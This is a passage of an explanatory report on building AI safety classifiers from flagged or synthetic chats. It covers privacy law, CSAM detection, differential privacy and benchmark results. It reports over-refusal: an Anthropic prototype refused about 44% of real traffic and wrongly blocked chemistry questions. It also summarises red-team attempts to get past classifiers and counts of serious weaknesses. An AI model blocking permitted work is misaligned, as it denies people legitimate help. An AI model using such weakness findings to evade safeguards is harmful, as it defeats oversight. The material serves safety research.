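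Random audits are harder to justify in one respect, because nothing about the chosen chats suggests a violation. But the EDPB accepts that a company may need personal data to avoid bias and errors, if it states that purpose and synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. A company that wants to know which violations its classifier misses in real traffic has a good argument that it can find out only by checking real chats.

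The UK has kept most of the GDPR, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this test. A company no longer has to weigh its interests against users' if it can show that using the data is necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime. The exemption doesn't cover chats that break a company's rules but no law.

### Using an old chat for a new purpose

The GDPR allows a company to reuse personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Users write to a chatbot to get an answer, so training a safety classifier on their flagged conversations is a new purpose. To decide whether it is compatible, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for users and any safeguards. The EDPB didn't analyse compatibility in its opinion and left the question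 to national authorities.

Training a classifier to catch a trick that someone has just used is closely linked to enforcing the rules against that person, while general safety research is less so. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected, if it has proper safeguards, but it is unclear how much of a company's internal research qualifies.

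If the company told users from the start that it trains on flagged chats, it can argue that training was one of the original purposes. This argument doesn't work for chats it collected before adding a purpose to its policy, as Anthropic did with safety research. Either way, the company needs a legal ground for the training.

### Health, sexuality and suspected crimes

The GDPR generally prohibits using data that reveal someone's health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions or ethnic origin. Exceptions include explicit consent and substantial public interest as defined in EU or national law. Legitimate interest isn't one of them, so a company can pass the three-part test for legitimate interest and still break the law.

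Flagged chats often contain this kind of information. A self-harm classifier needs chats about self-harm, many of which reveal something about the writer's health. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the protected categories broadly, to include data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. That weakens an argument the company could make, that a question about suicide doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the writer's health because a novelist or a worried parent might ask it.

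The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling against Meta, which covers companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time. The prohibition on processing sensitive data then applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. For classifiers that deal with self-harm or sexual content, this may be a bigger obstacle than the three-part test. A company could ask for explicit consent if it respects every user's choice, but it would need a law that authorises it to train on flagged chats despite an opt-out.

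The law separately protects data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company can generally use such data only under official control or where the law authorises it. The law is less clear about when a company's own suspicion turns a chat into data about an offence, especially since about six in seven flags in the example are wrong. UK law explicitly includes alleged offences in this category, but it also permits some uses for preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

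### Objecting and asking for deletion

When a company relies on legitimate interest to process personal data, people have a right to object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. People have this right even if the company's terms offer no opt-out for flagged chats.

The right is weaker than an opt-out because the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. It might have them for a chat with detailed instructions for a new attack. It would have a harder time justifying a refusal for a nurse's harmless question about fatal doses, particularly if it already has hundreds of similar questions. But the nurse may never learn that the classifier flagged the question.

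A person can also gain the right to have their data erased if they successfully object to its use or if the use is unlawful. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" once a model has trained on the data. That is less true of a safety classifier that the company regularly retrains.

### When is a classifier itself personal data?

If someone could recover personal information from a classifier, the GDPR can apply to the classifier as well as to the stored chats. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. A model can fail this test even though it contains only numbers. When authorities assess that chance, they have to consider all the methods that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely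 to use.

Because the standard protects every individual, a low average success rate for membership inference isn't enough to show that a classifier is anonymous. The EDPB wants authorities to review the company's documents on how it chose its data, limited memorisation and tested the model against attacks, rather than rely on its word. The EDPB also notes that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested.

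Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on who can access it. Authorities may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. A private linear probe that outputs a score is therefore much more likely to count as anonymous than a large classifier with published weights.

Whether the classifier is anonymous also affects what happens if the company had no right to train on the chats. The EDPB considers three situations:

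| Does the classifier retain personal data? | Who uses it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company that trained it | May make later use unlawful too, depending on the case |
| Yes | Another company | Authorities ask whether that company properly checked how the classifier was developed |
| No | Either company | Doesn't make later use unlawful |

In all three situations, authorities can still act against the original training. They can fine the company or order it to erase the unlawful part of the training data or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the classifier. Any such order has to be proportionate, and the EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy authorities can take into account.

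The second situation matters for open safety classifiers. A business that downloads one should ask whether it was trained on real conversations and whether a court or regulator has found that training unlawful. In the third situation, the company could pay a fine and continue using the classifier. The GDPR would still apply when the classifier scans new chats, and the company would need a legal basis before using those chats to train a replacement.

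### How far has the EU's reform got?

The European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In June 2026, the member states gave final approval to the part that amends the EU's AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and that part has been in force since July. The part that would amend the GDPR isn't law.

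The member states agreed on their negotiating position for that part on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new Article 88 bis would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Many already do, but the law on this has been disputed. People could object whichever legal ground the company used.

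A draft from the member states rejected the article in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but a leaked draft had brought it back by September. In *KI*, the privacy campaign group noyb called the leaked draft a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argued that companies would no longer have to weigh the interests in each case. Cornelißen, however, concludes that the October text keeps this balancing test.

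The proposed exception for sensitive data may matter more for flagged chats. It would cover such data only if they were in the training set incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The exception might help the developer of a malware classifier if a user happened to mention an illness, but it probably wouldn't help the developer of a self-harm classifier, who collects chats about self-harm on purpose. European data protection authorities have asked for the exception's scope to be clarified, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

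White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. But they would add a rule that data with the names replaced don't count as personal for a third party who can't identify anyone from them. Anthropic can relink flagged text to a user's ID, so the rule wouldn't exempt Anthropic. Contractors who label chats on a company's behalf would also remain under the GDPR.

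Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament was due to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides could negotiate. But *Digital Omnibus*, published in December by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the largest party group has paused Parliament's talks. For now, companies have to follow the existing GDPR.

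### Orders to delete data and models in the US

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices and enforces a children's online privacy law. In 2023, it accused Amazon of indefinitely keeping recordings of children made by its voice assistant, Alexa, and disregarding parents' requests to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and a federal court entered the settlement order that July (Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*).

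Amazon had to delete certain voice recordings and location data, as well as inactive child profiles unless a parent asked to keep them. The FTC announced that the order would also prohibit Amazon from using such data to train its algorithms. The announcement doesn't list any existing models that Amazon had to delete. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* defines "data product" very broadly, to include predictions made from the data and services improved with them, but stopping future training is still very different from destroying a trained model.

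The FTC went further that year in a case against Ring, Amazon's home security company. It accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring had to delete videos, as well as models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The case resembles the labelling of flagged chats because people had looked at private material to prepare it for training.

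The FTC drew on the two cases to tell companies not to "secretly use customers' personal information" for their algorithms. A company that openly explains how it uses flagged chats is in a stronger position. But under the FTC's long-standing deception policy, accurate details in the text may not correct a misleading headline. The FTC could therefore ask whether users who read in Anthropic's summary that they have "full control" would understand that they can't refuse training on flagged chats.

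Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided when a company must delete a model. It is also unclear how the FTC would treat a classifier trained on both lawful and unlawful data. If 100 of 100,000 training examples were unlawful, retraining the classifier without those examples might be enough, and deleting it could remove a useful protection for other users.

### State privacy laws

About twenty states have broad privacy laws, and many make generous exceptions for safety work. Californians can ask a company to delete their data, but the company can keep data that are reasonably necessary for security or for resisting illegal acts. Virginia requires consent before a company uses sensitive data such as a health diagnosis, but it lets companies use data to stop illegal or malicious activity and for internal research to improve products, if the use is necessary and proportionate.

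These exceptions fit some flagged chats better than others. Asking for help with fraud may be part of a crime, but asking about suicide usually isn't. Washington's My Health My Data Act has an exception for illegal activity but, unlike Virginia's law, no broad exception for improving products, so a company may need consent to train on a Washington user's chat about self-harm. People can sue under the Washington law, which makes a mistake riskier.

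Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to say whether they use personal data to train large language models. Many safety classifiers are built on such models, so a company that trains only its classifiers on users' chats may have to disclose this too.

### Child sexual abuse material

Images of child sexual abuse are the hardest case, because a detector is badly needed and the training data are illegal to possess. When US providers learn of apparent abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), though federal law doesn't require them to search for it. They must then preserve what they reported for a year, which the REPORT Act of 2024 extended from 90 days. The Act also allows providers to keep the material longer to reduce or prevent online child exploitation.

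It is unsettled whether the Act permits a provider to train a detector on the material. Training would serve the Act's purpose, but its text mentions only preserving material. Possession is otherwise a serious crime with no general exception for research or AI development, and moving images to a training system usually creates more copies. Providers must also minimize the number of employees with access.

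The US federal ban on possessing child sexual abuse material covers visual material, so it doesn't generally apply to a written chat that sexualises a child. A developer can therefore train a text classifier for such chats, as OpenAI did, subject to privacy law. But a chat can include uploaded images, and the law differs in some countries, such as Canada, whose definition includes some written material.

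In Europe, the law varies by country. EU law requires member states to punish possession of child sexual abuse images but lets them allow it for purposes such as scientific work or detecting crime. The UK has a defence for people who need to copy an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, though it is uncertain how far this would protect a company building a commercial detector. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting approved AI developers and child protection organisations test whether models can generate abuse images. That would remove a legal risk from testing models, which is different from training a detector on real images.

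Developers have several ways to avoid holding the images. The most common is to compare uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, which NCMEC and similar organisations make from known abuse images. A company can use the list without having the originals. Some hashes still match after an image has been resized or slightly edited, but none can match an entirely new image, including one generated by AI.

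To find new images, a developer can combine two classifiers trained on lawful material, one that recognises sexual content, trained on pictures of adults, and one that estimates age, trained on ordinary photographs. An image that scores high on both goes to a reviewer. Both classifiers have to work, so if each catches 90% of the relevant images and their errors are independent, together they catch only 81%. They may also flag innocent family photographs, such as one of a child in the bath.

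A classifier trained on confirmed abuse images can learn what such images look like, but training it requires an organisation with authority to hold them. Thorn, a US child protection charity, has trained its image classifier partly on data from NCMEC's reporting system. A developer can also send its training program to an authorised organisation, which runs it on its own computers and returns only the finished classifier. The developer never possesses the images, but it also can't look at them to find out why the classifier makes mistakes.

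## Can invented conversations replace real ones?

A company that trains its classifier on invented conversations doesn't have to store, label or train on its users' chats, so it avoids many privacy and legal problems. In 2022, adding such synthetic data in bulk made OpenAI's classifier worse, but language models now write much better. Anthropic has since trained its weapons-misuse classifiers mostly on model-written conversations.

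### How to write a training set

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with obtaining or producing restricted chemicals. Its list of permitted topics is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and water purification. It also lists fake IDs and Ponzi schemes as harmless, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons content.

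A model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with replies. Each conversation is labeled according to the category it was written for, so nobody has to read it to decide whether it breaks the rules. Another model removes any refusals. The developer then has the examples translated and paraphrased, so that the same request appears in many languages and styles. Finally, the developer trains the classifier on these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text. Anthropic collected its pool from contractors, not users.

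A model can generate a large set of conversations from a short list of users and situations. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used a model to generate 10 users and 200 situations from a written rule. Each user was meant to be someone who could plausibly break the rule or follow it, which should keep a classifier from judging requests by who is asking. With up to 15 dialogues for each combination of user, situation and verdict, the maximum was 10 × 200 × 2 × 15 = 60,000, and the final dataset had 53,333.

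Additional examples are less useful if they are all alike, and a model given the same instruction repeatedly tends to write the same few conversations. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) gives its main finding in the title. Its prompt for the generator lists 25 opening phrases the model has already used and must avoid.

*BARRED* lists the ways conversations can differ and generates examples for each. It also checks the labels through a debate, in which one model defends the intended label and a panel of other models has to agree. In one example, the rule was about customers who repeat or rephrase the same message. The generator wrote a chat in which a customer asked whether adding bets to a combined wager would raise the payout, then whether it would lower it. A judge objected that these could count as the same question, so the generator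 rewrote the chat.

Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones. When Sharma and colleagues included synthetic examples of permitted topics, their classifiers became over 40% better at stopping attacks. Without such examples, a classifier may give high scores to innocent questions about chemistry. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking those questions, and more attacks get through.

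### What happened on real traffic

About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat Anthropic's prototype, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. This result is less impressive because the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version covering chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted topics, more training data and new thresholds. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million conversations. In automated tests with kinds of attack left out of its training, the protected chatbot refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

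People who asked about chemistry faced more false refusals. In a set of real chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They also wrongly blocked 26% of very difficult chemistry questions and 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the older classifier design with three newer ones, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

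| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Reply checked together with its prompt | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. In the 2025 tests, the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a chatbot. On that baseline, the newest would add less than 1%.

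The newest design explains little of the drop in false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design's rate was only 0.073%.

The evidence on protection is also thin because the counts are small. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the oldest design and two, five and one in the others. If the newest design were no better than the oldest and every attempt had the same chance of success, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness.

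These classifiers didn't depend entirely on invented text. Anthropic used real conversations from WildChat to set the thresholds and its own traffic to measure refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also tested some classifiers only on attacks by people whose exchanges weren't in the training data, which implies that other testers' exchanges were. But the testers wrote their attacks as part of a test, so using their text is very different from using a private chat.

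Real traffic can improve a synthetic training set without becoming part of it. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding topics that one version of their classifier refused too often, adding them to the list of permitted topics and retraining. A company could learn from novelists' chats by adding "fiction about poison" to its list and generating examples. It would still have to discover the false positives, but it wouldn't need to train on any novelist's text.

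### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons pose another difficulty, because some of the knowledge a developer needs is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two organizations built a classifier without exchanging either.

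NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a secrecy level low enough to share with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts from examples the agency provided. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to refine the classifier.

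Both sides could thus look at the synthetic prompts together. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the prompts were also used to train the classifier, while Anthropic describes using them only for testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the test results would overstate how well the classifier works.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. These three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts were concerning. About 80 were therefore harmless, too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80.

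The classifier did produce false positives when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic but published no error rates for that traffic, so outsiders can't compare its performance on real and invented conversations.

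### A few real chats as patterns

Developers can also show a model a few real chats and ask it to write many similar ones. *GRAID* (2025) started with 600 examples per category from public datasets, generated another 600 per category, and then added 1,200 more examples. Companies may use far more real text. At Sangfor, Ming and colleagues generate examples from a pool of over 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless texts, which staff collected from live traffic and internal attack exercises.

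Using real conversations as patterns helps the model write like real users, but it may also copy their private details. Suppose a woman describes threats from a former partner and mentions her workplace and the school her children attend. A model that writes 100 variations of her chat may change her name but keep the school. The company could then delete her chat and still have her details in dozens of training examples, which nobody may think to check because they are supposed to be fictional.

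*Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) tests a defence that shows the model three real documents with their private details identified, then prevents it from writing those words. Like masking, this protects only the details that a person or program recognised as private.

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) found details that looked personal in 0.5% to 1.2% of its synthetic texts. At that rate, 20 to 48 of 4,000 generated chats would contain such details. The model may have invented many of these details, so the figure doesn't measure how much it copied from its input. Newer models produced fewer of them than older ones, which tended to repeat their input more directly.

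A developer can instead train the generator on private text, but the synthetic text can then leak private information even if nobody outside the company has access to the generator. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted test texts in sets of film reviews and news articles, trained a model on each set and had it write synthetic versions. Using only the synthetic text, their attack had a 71% chance of ranking a planted film review above one left out of training. The chance was 66% for news articles, and guessing would give 50%. The planted texts appeared several times in the training data, which makes detection easier. A text had to appear eight times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model itself. Releasing only the synthetic text is therefore safer than releasing the model, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Differential privacy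 can put a formal limit on the leakage.

Generating conversations from flagged chats also preserves the gaps in the flags. In the earlier example with two forms of violation, the 800 flagged violations included 760 of the familiar form and 40 of the unfamiliar one. If a model writes ten variations of each, the new set has 7,600 familiar violations and 400 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar form still makes up 5% of the set, although it makes up 20% of real violations.

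A developer who knows about the imbalance can correct it by generating about 48 variations of each unfamiliar chat instead of ten. But variations of those 40 chats may still look nothing like the 160 violations that the old classifier missed. Generating variations also multiplies labeling errors. If a reviewer wrongly marks one novelist's chat as violating and the developer generates variations of it, the new classifier may train on 48 harmless stories labeled as violations.

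### Could a classifier just read the rule?

A model that is given the policy each time it classifies a conversation, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, may not need a training set for each rule. OpenAI recommends this approach for subtle subjects, for harms with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for work where a well-explained decision matters more than speed.

These models still need training, but they learn a general skill instead of a single rule. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gives a model several policies at once and counts a verdict only if it is right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, the model it was built from scored 32.5%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

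In a prompt, good instructions can work about as well as examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 with Bluesky's written rules and 0.59 with examples of earlier decisions. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so that difference isn't meaningful, but both scores were far above the 0.22 of Bluesky's own system. Adding details about what counts as a violation roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged. Meta's Llama Guard, which has fixed categories from its training, did poorly even with Bluesky's full policy.

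For a single known rule, training usually still works better. *BARRED* compares a small model trained only on synthetic examples with the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The table shows each model's accuracy on tests compiled by people and on synthetic tests.

| Task | Trained, human test | Trained, synthetic test | Policy-reading, human test | Policy-reading, synthetic test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
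| Spotting repeated messages | 96% | 93% | 89% | 86% |
| Protecting employees' locations | 87% | 98% | 77% | 93% |
| Checking research plans | 93% | 98% | 87% | 88% |
| Checking health advice | 89% | 99% | 75% | 81% |

The trained model did better on every test. Its makers work for Plurai, the company that developed the method. On average, the model scored about six points higher on the synthetic tests than on the human ones, probably because the synthetic tests were easier rather than because it had adapted to synthetic text. Without training on this data, gpt-oss-safeguard also scored five points higher on the synthetic tests.

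Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, also found that training gave a large advantage. On their own test, their classifier scored more than 10 F1 points higher than the specialised safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, and used less than half as much computation. General-purpose models given the policy came closer, and one had an F1 of 88.5% on users' requests, against the classifier's 88.8%.

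That near tie disappeared when Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag only 5% of the harmless requests. Their classifier then caught 78.6% of the harmful ones, while the general-purpose model caught 46.6%. Models that reason before they answer tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold removes many correct flags along with the false ones. This is a serious weakness in a safety classifier because a company would want to flag far fewer than 5% of harmless conversations. Even that rate would produce nearly 50,000 false flags in the example of a million conversations.

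On public tests, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, the best general-purpose models did slightly better than the trained classifier but used much more computing power. The classifier's training data also included some real conversations from WildChat, so its results don't show what synthetic data can achieve alone.

*BELLS-O* (2026) reports how many harmful replies different systems caught. At its strict setting, Qwen3Guard, a trained classifier, caught more than the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard in 10 of 11 categories. It caught 100% of harmful replies involving sexual content, compared with 81% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the gap was smaller for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at 100% and 97%. A strict setting may also flag more harmless replies, so these figures alone don't show that Qwen3Guard is the better classifier.

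The computing power that policy-reading models need limits their use more than their accuracy does. OpenAI said that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of its total computing power in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to select content for its Safety Reasoner, so a violation they miss may never reach the model that could have detected it.

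If a company uses language models to label training data for a cheaper classifier, some labels will be wrong. The panel of models that labelled much of Ovalle and colleagues' data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

### What invented conversations leave out

A synthetic training set covers only what its makers thought to include. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets its constitution before generating any examples, so it generates none for a kind of misuse the constitution omits. Harmless conversations can be missing too, as the false flags on Middle East news showed. When Sharma and colleagues left out any one of three groups of permitted topics, performance fell, especially for the classifier that checked replies.

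Synthetic data speeds up the response to new misuse more than it helps anyone discover it. Generating more text doesn't reveal how users' behaviour has changed, as Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*. But once a company learns of a new harm, it can write a rule and generate thousands of examples without waiting for enough real cases.

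Invented conversations may also differ from real ones in ways that people don't notice. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a classifier could tell real images from synthetic ones with very high confidence. The researchers then deliberately trained another classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It did badly on real images, but testing it only on synthetic ones wouldn't have revealed this. No ordinary developer would train a classifier that way, and text may behave differently, so the experiment shows only that a classifier can do well on synthetic data and still fail on real data.

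Invented examples reflect the preferences and restrictions of the model that writes them. The developers of *Baszta*, the Polish classifier, asked a commercial model for examples about self-harm, but the service's content filter blocked all but 14 of 200 requests, so they combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts into 200 prompts instead. Sentences built this way are likely to be more uniform than what people in distress would write, so the filter left the classifier with poorer examples of a harm it was supposed to recognise. Anthropic can avoid this by using a model that doesn't refuse, which is harder for most outside developers.

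Ovalle and colleagues advise companies to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false positive rates on real traffic may differ from those in tests. Setting thresholds takes far fewer real conversations than training does. Almost all traffic is harmless, so when a classifier flags far more conversations than break the rules, the share it flags is close to its false positive rate. Anyone can count the flags without reading the conversations, and doing so would have made the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's prototype obvious.

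Missed violations are much harder to count than refusals. Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations was large enough to measure a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, but at the example's base rate it would contain only about five violations. Attacks invented by a model or paid testers can't replace random audits, because they don't show what a company's own users get past the classifier.

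## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation, such as a trained classifier or a set of synthetic chats. The developer achieves it by adding a measured amount of randomness. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas tests show only that a classifier resists the attacks tried so far.

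Let *D* be a training set, and let *D′* be the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let *M* be the randomised procedure that turns a training set into a result. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Any output of a differentially private procedure would have been almost as likely without your conversation. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the probability can change, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 allows the probability of any result to change by a factor of at most about 2.7, while ε = 8 allows a factor of about 3,000. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong.

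### What ε and δ mean for one person

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain conversation was in the training set. The table shows how sure the attacker can become after studying the classifier, starting from either a 50% or a 0.58% chance that it was. The second figure is the share of the example's million conversations that the classifier flags.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0.58% |
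|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.64% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 10% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 95% |

These are upper limits for an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other conversation in the training set. Real attackers usually know much less, so a classifier trained with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack. But the mathematical guarantee at ε = 8 rules out very little, so the company has to rely on tests again.

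The second number, δ, is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of conversations. With 5,795 flagged conversations, a procedure that published one of them in full, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/5,795, even though it would expose one person.

A classifier trained with differential privacy can still learn what many conversations have in common. If hundreds of people use the same trick to get malware, the classifier can learn the trick, because removing any one of their chats would barely change the result. The guarantee also holds however the result is used later. A company can copy, edit or publish a differentially private set of synthetic chats, or train ten classifiers on it, without using more of the privacy budget, as long as it doesn't go back to the original conversations.

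### Adding noise during training

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each of the model's weights to reduce its errors on that batch. DP-SGD changes this in four steps:

1. It picks a random batch and calculates a separate gradient for each conversation.
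2. It "clips" each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to exactly that length.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise, and uses the total to update the weights.
4. It records how much of the privacy budget the update used, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

If *gᵢ* is the gradient for conversation *i* and *B* is the batch size, the update follows

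(1/*B*) × (Σ *gᵢ* / max(1, ‖*gᵢ*‖/*C*) + noise),

where the noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation *σC*. Clipping ensures that no conversation can contribute more than *C* to the sum, so the developer knows how much noise is enough to hide it. Picking batches at random also saves budget, because a conversation can't influence an update if it isn't in the batch.

DP-SGD takes much more computation than ordinary training. It has to calculate a separate gradient for every conversation, and it works best with large batches, in which the noise matters less. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019), training a model to recognise plants and animals for 30 passes through the images took about four days with DP-SGD and eight hours without it.

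A company could train its safety classifier directly with DP-SGD, or it could generate private synthetic conversations and train the classifier on those in the ordinary way. Generating synthetic text is harder to do well, because the text has to preserve more of the original than a single classifier needs. But staff can then read the training data, remove bad examples and fix labels, which they can't do with the original conversations without exposing users.

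### Fine-tuning a private generator

One way to make private synthetic text is to train a language model on the real text with DP-SGD and then have it write new examples. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) tests this on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and AG News articles, all public data that the researchers treated as private. They used a model with 8 billion weights to write synthetic versions, trained small classifiers on those versions, and tested the classifiers on real text. The table gives the accuracy of the classifiers based on BERT, a small language model.

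| What the classifier trained on | ε | IMDB | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real text, ordinary training | No limit | 93.7% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Real text, DP-SGD | 1 | 88.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Synthetic text, all generator weights trained | 1 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| Synthetic text, few generator weights trained | 1 | 90.0% | 95.5% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic text, few generator weights trained | 10 | 91.3% | 95.9% | 90.0% |

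The best results came from LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of added weights, here about 20 million. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Training 20 million weights instead of 8 billion therefore cuts that length by a factor of about 20.

On the two sets of reviews, classifiers trained on synthetic text did slightly better than those trained on real text with DP-SGD. This is surprising, since the synthetic text can't contain more information about the private reviews than the real text does. The likely explanation is that the generator had already learned a lot about English from public text and passed some of it on to the classifiers.

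The generator's earlier training can also undermine the guarantee. DP-SGD protects only the text used in the private training run, so a review that was also in the generator's earlier training data gets no protection. Kurakin and colleagues therefore removed passages from the generator's original training data that also appeared in the three datasets. Earlier studies had used GPT-2, whose training data probably included some of the same film reviews. An AI company faces the same problem if its generator was already trained on the user chats it now wants to protect.

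### Combining predictions from many conversations

In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) keep the model's weights fixed. They put each private text in a separate prompt that asks for a similar text, and run about 250 of these prompts in parallel. For each prompt, the model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The method limits the scores to a fixed range, averages them across the prompts, and picks the next token at random, with probabilities based on the averages. It then adds that token to all the prompts and repeats the process.

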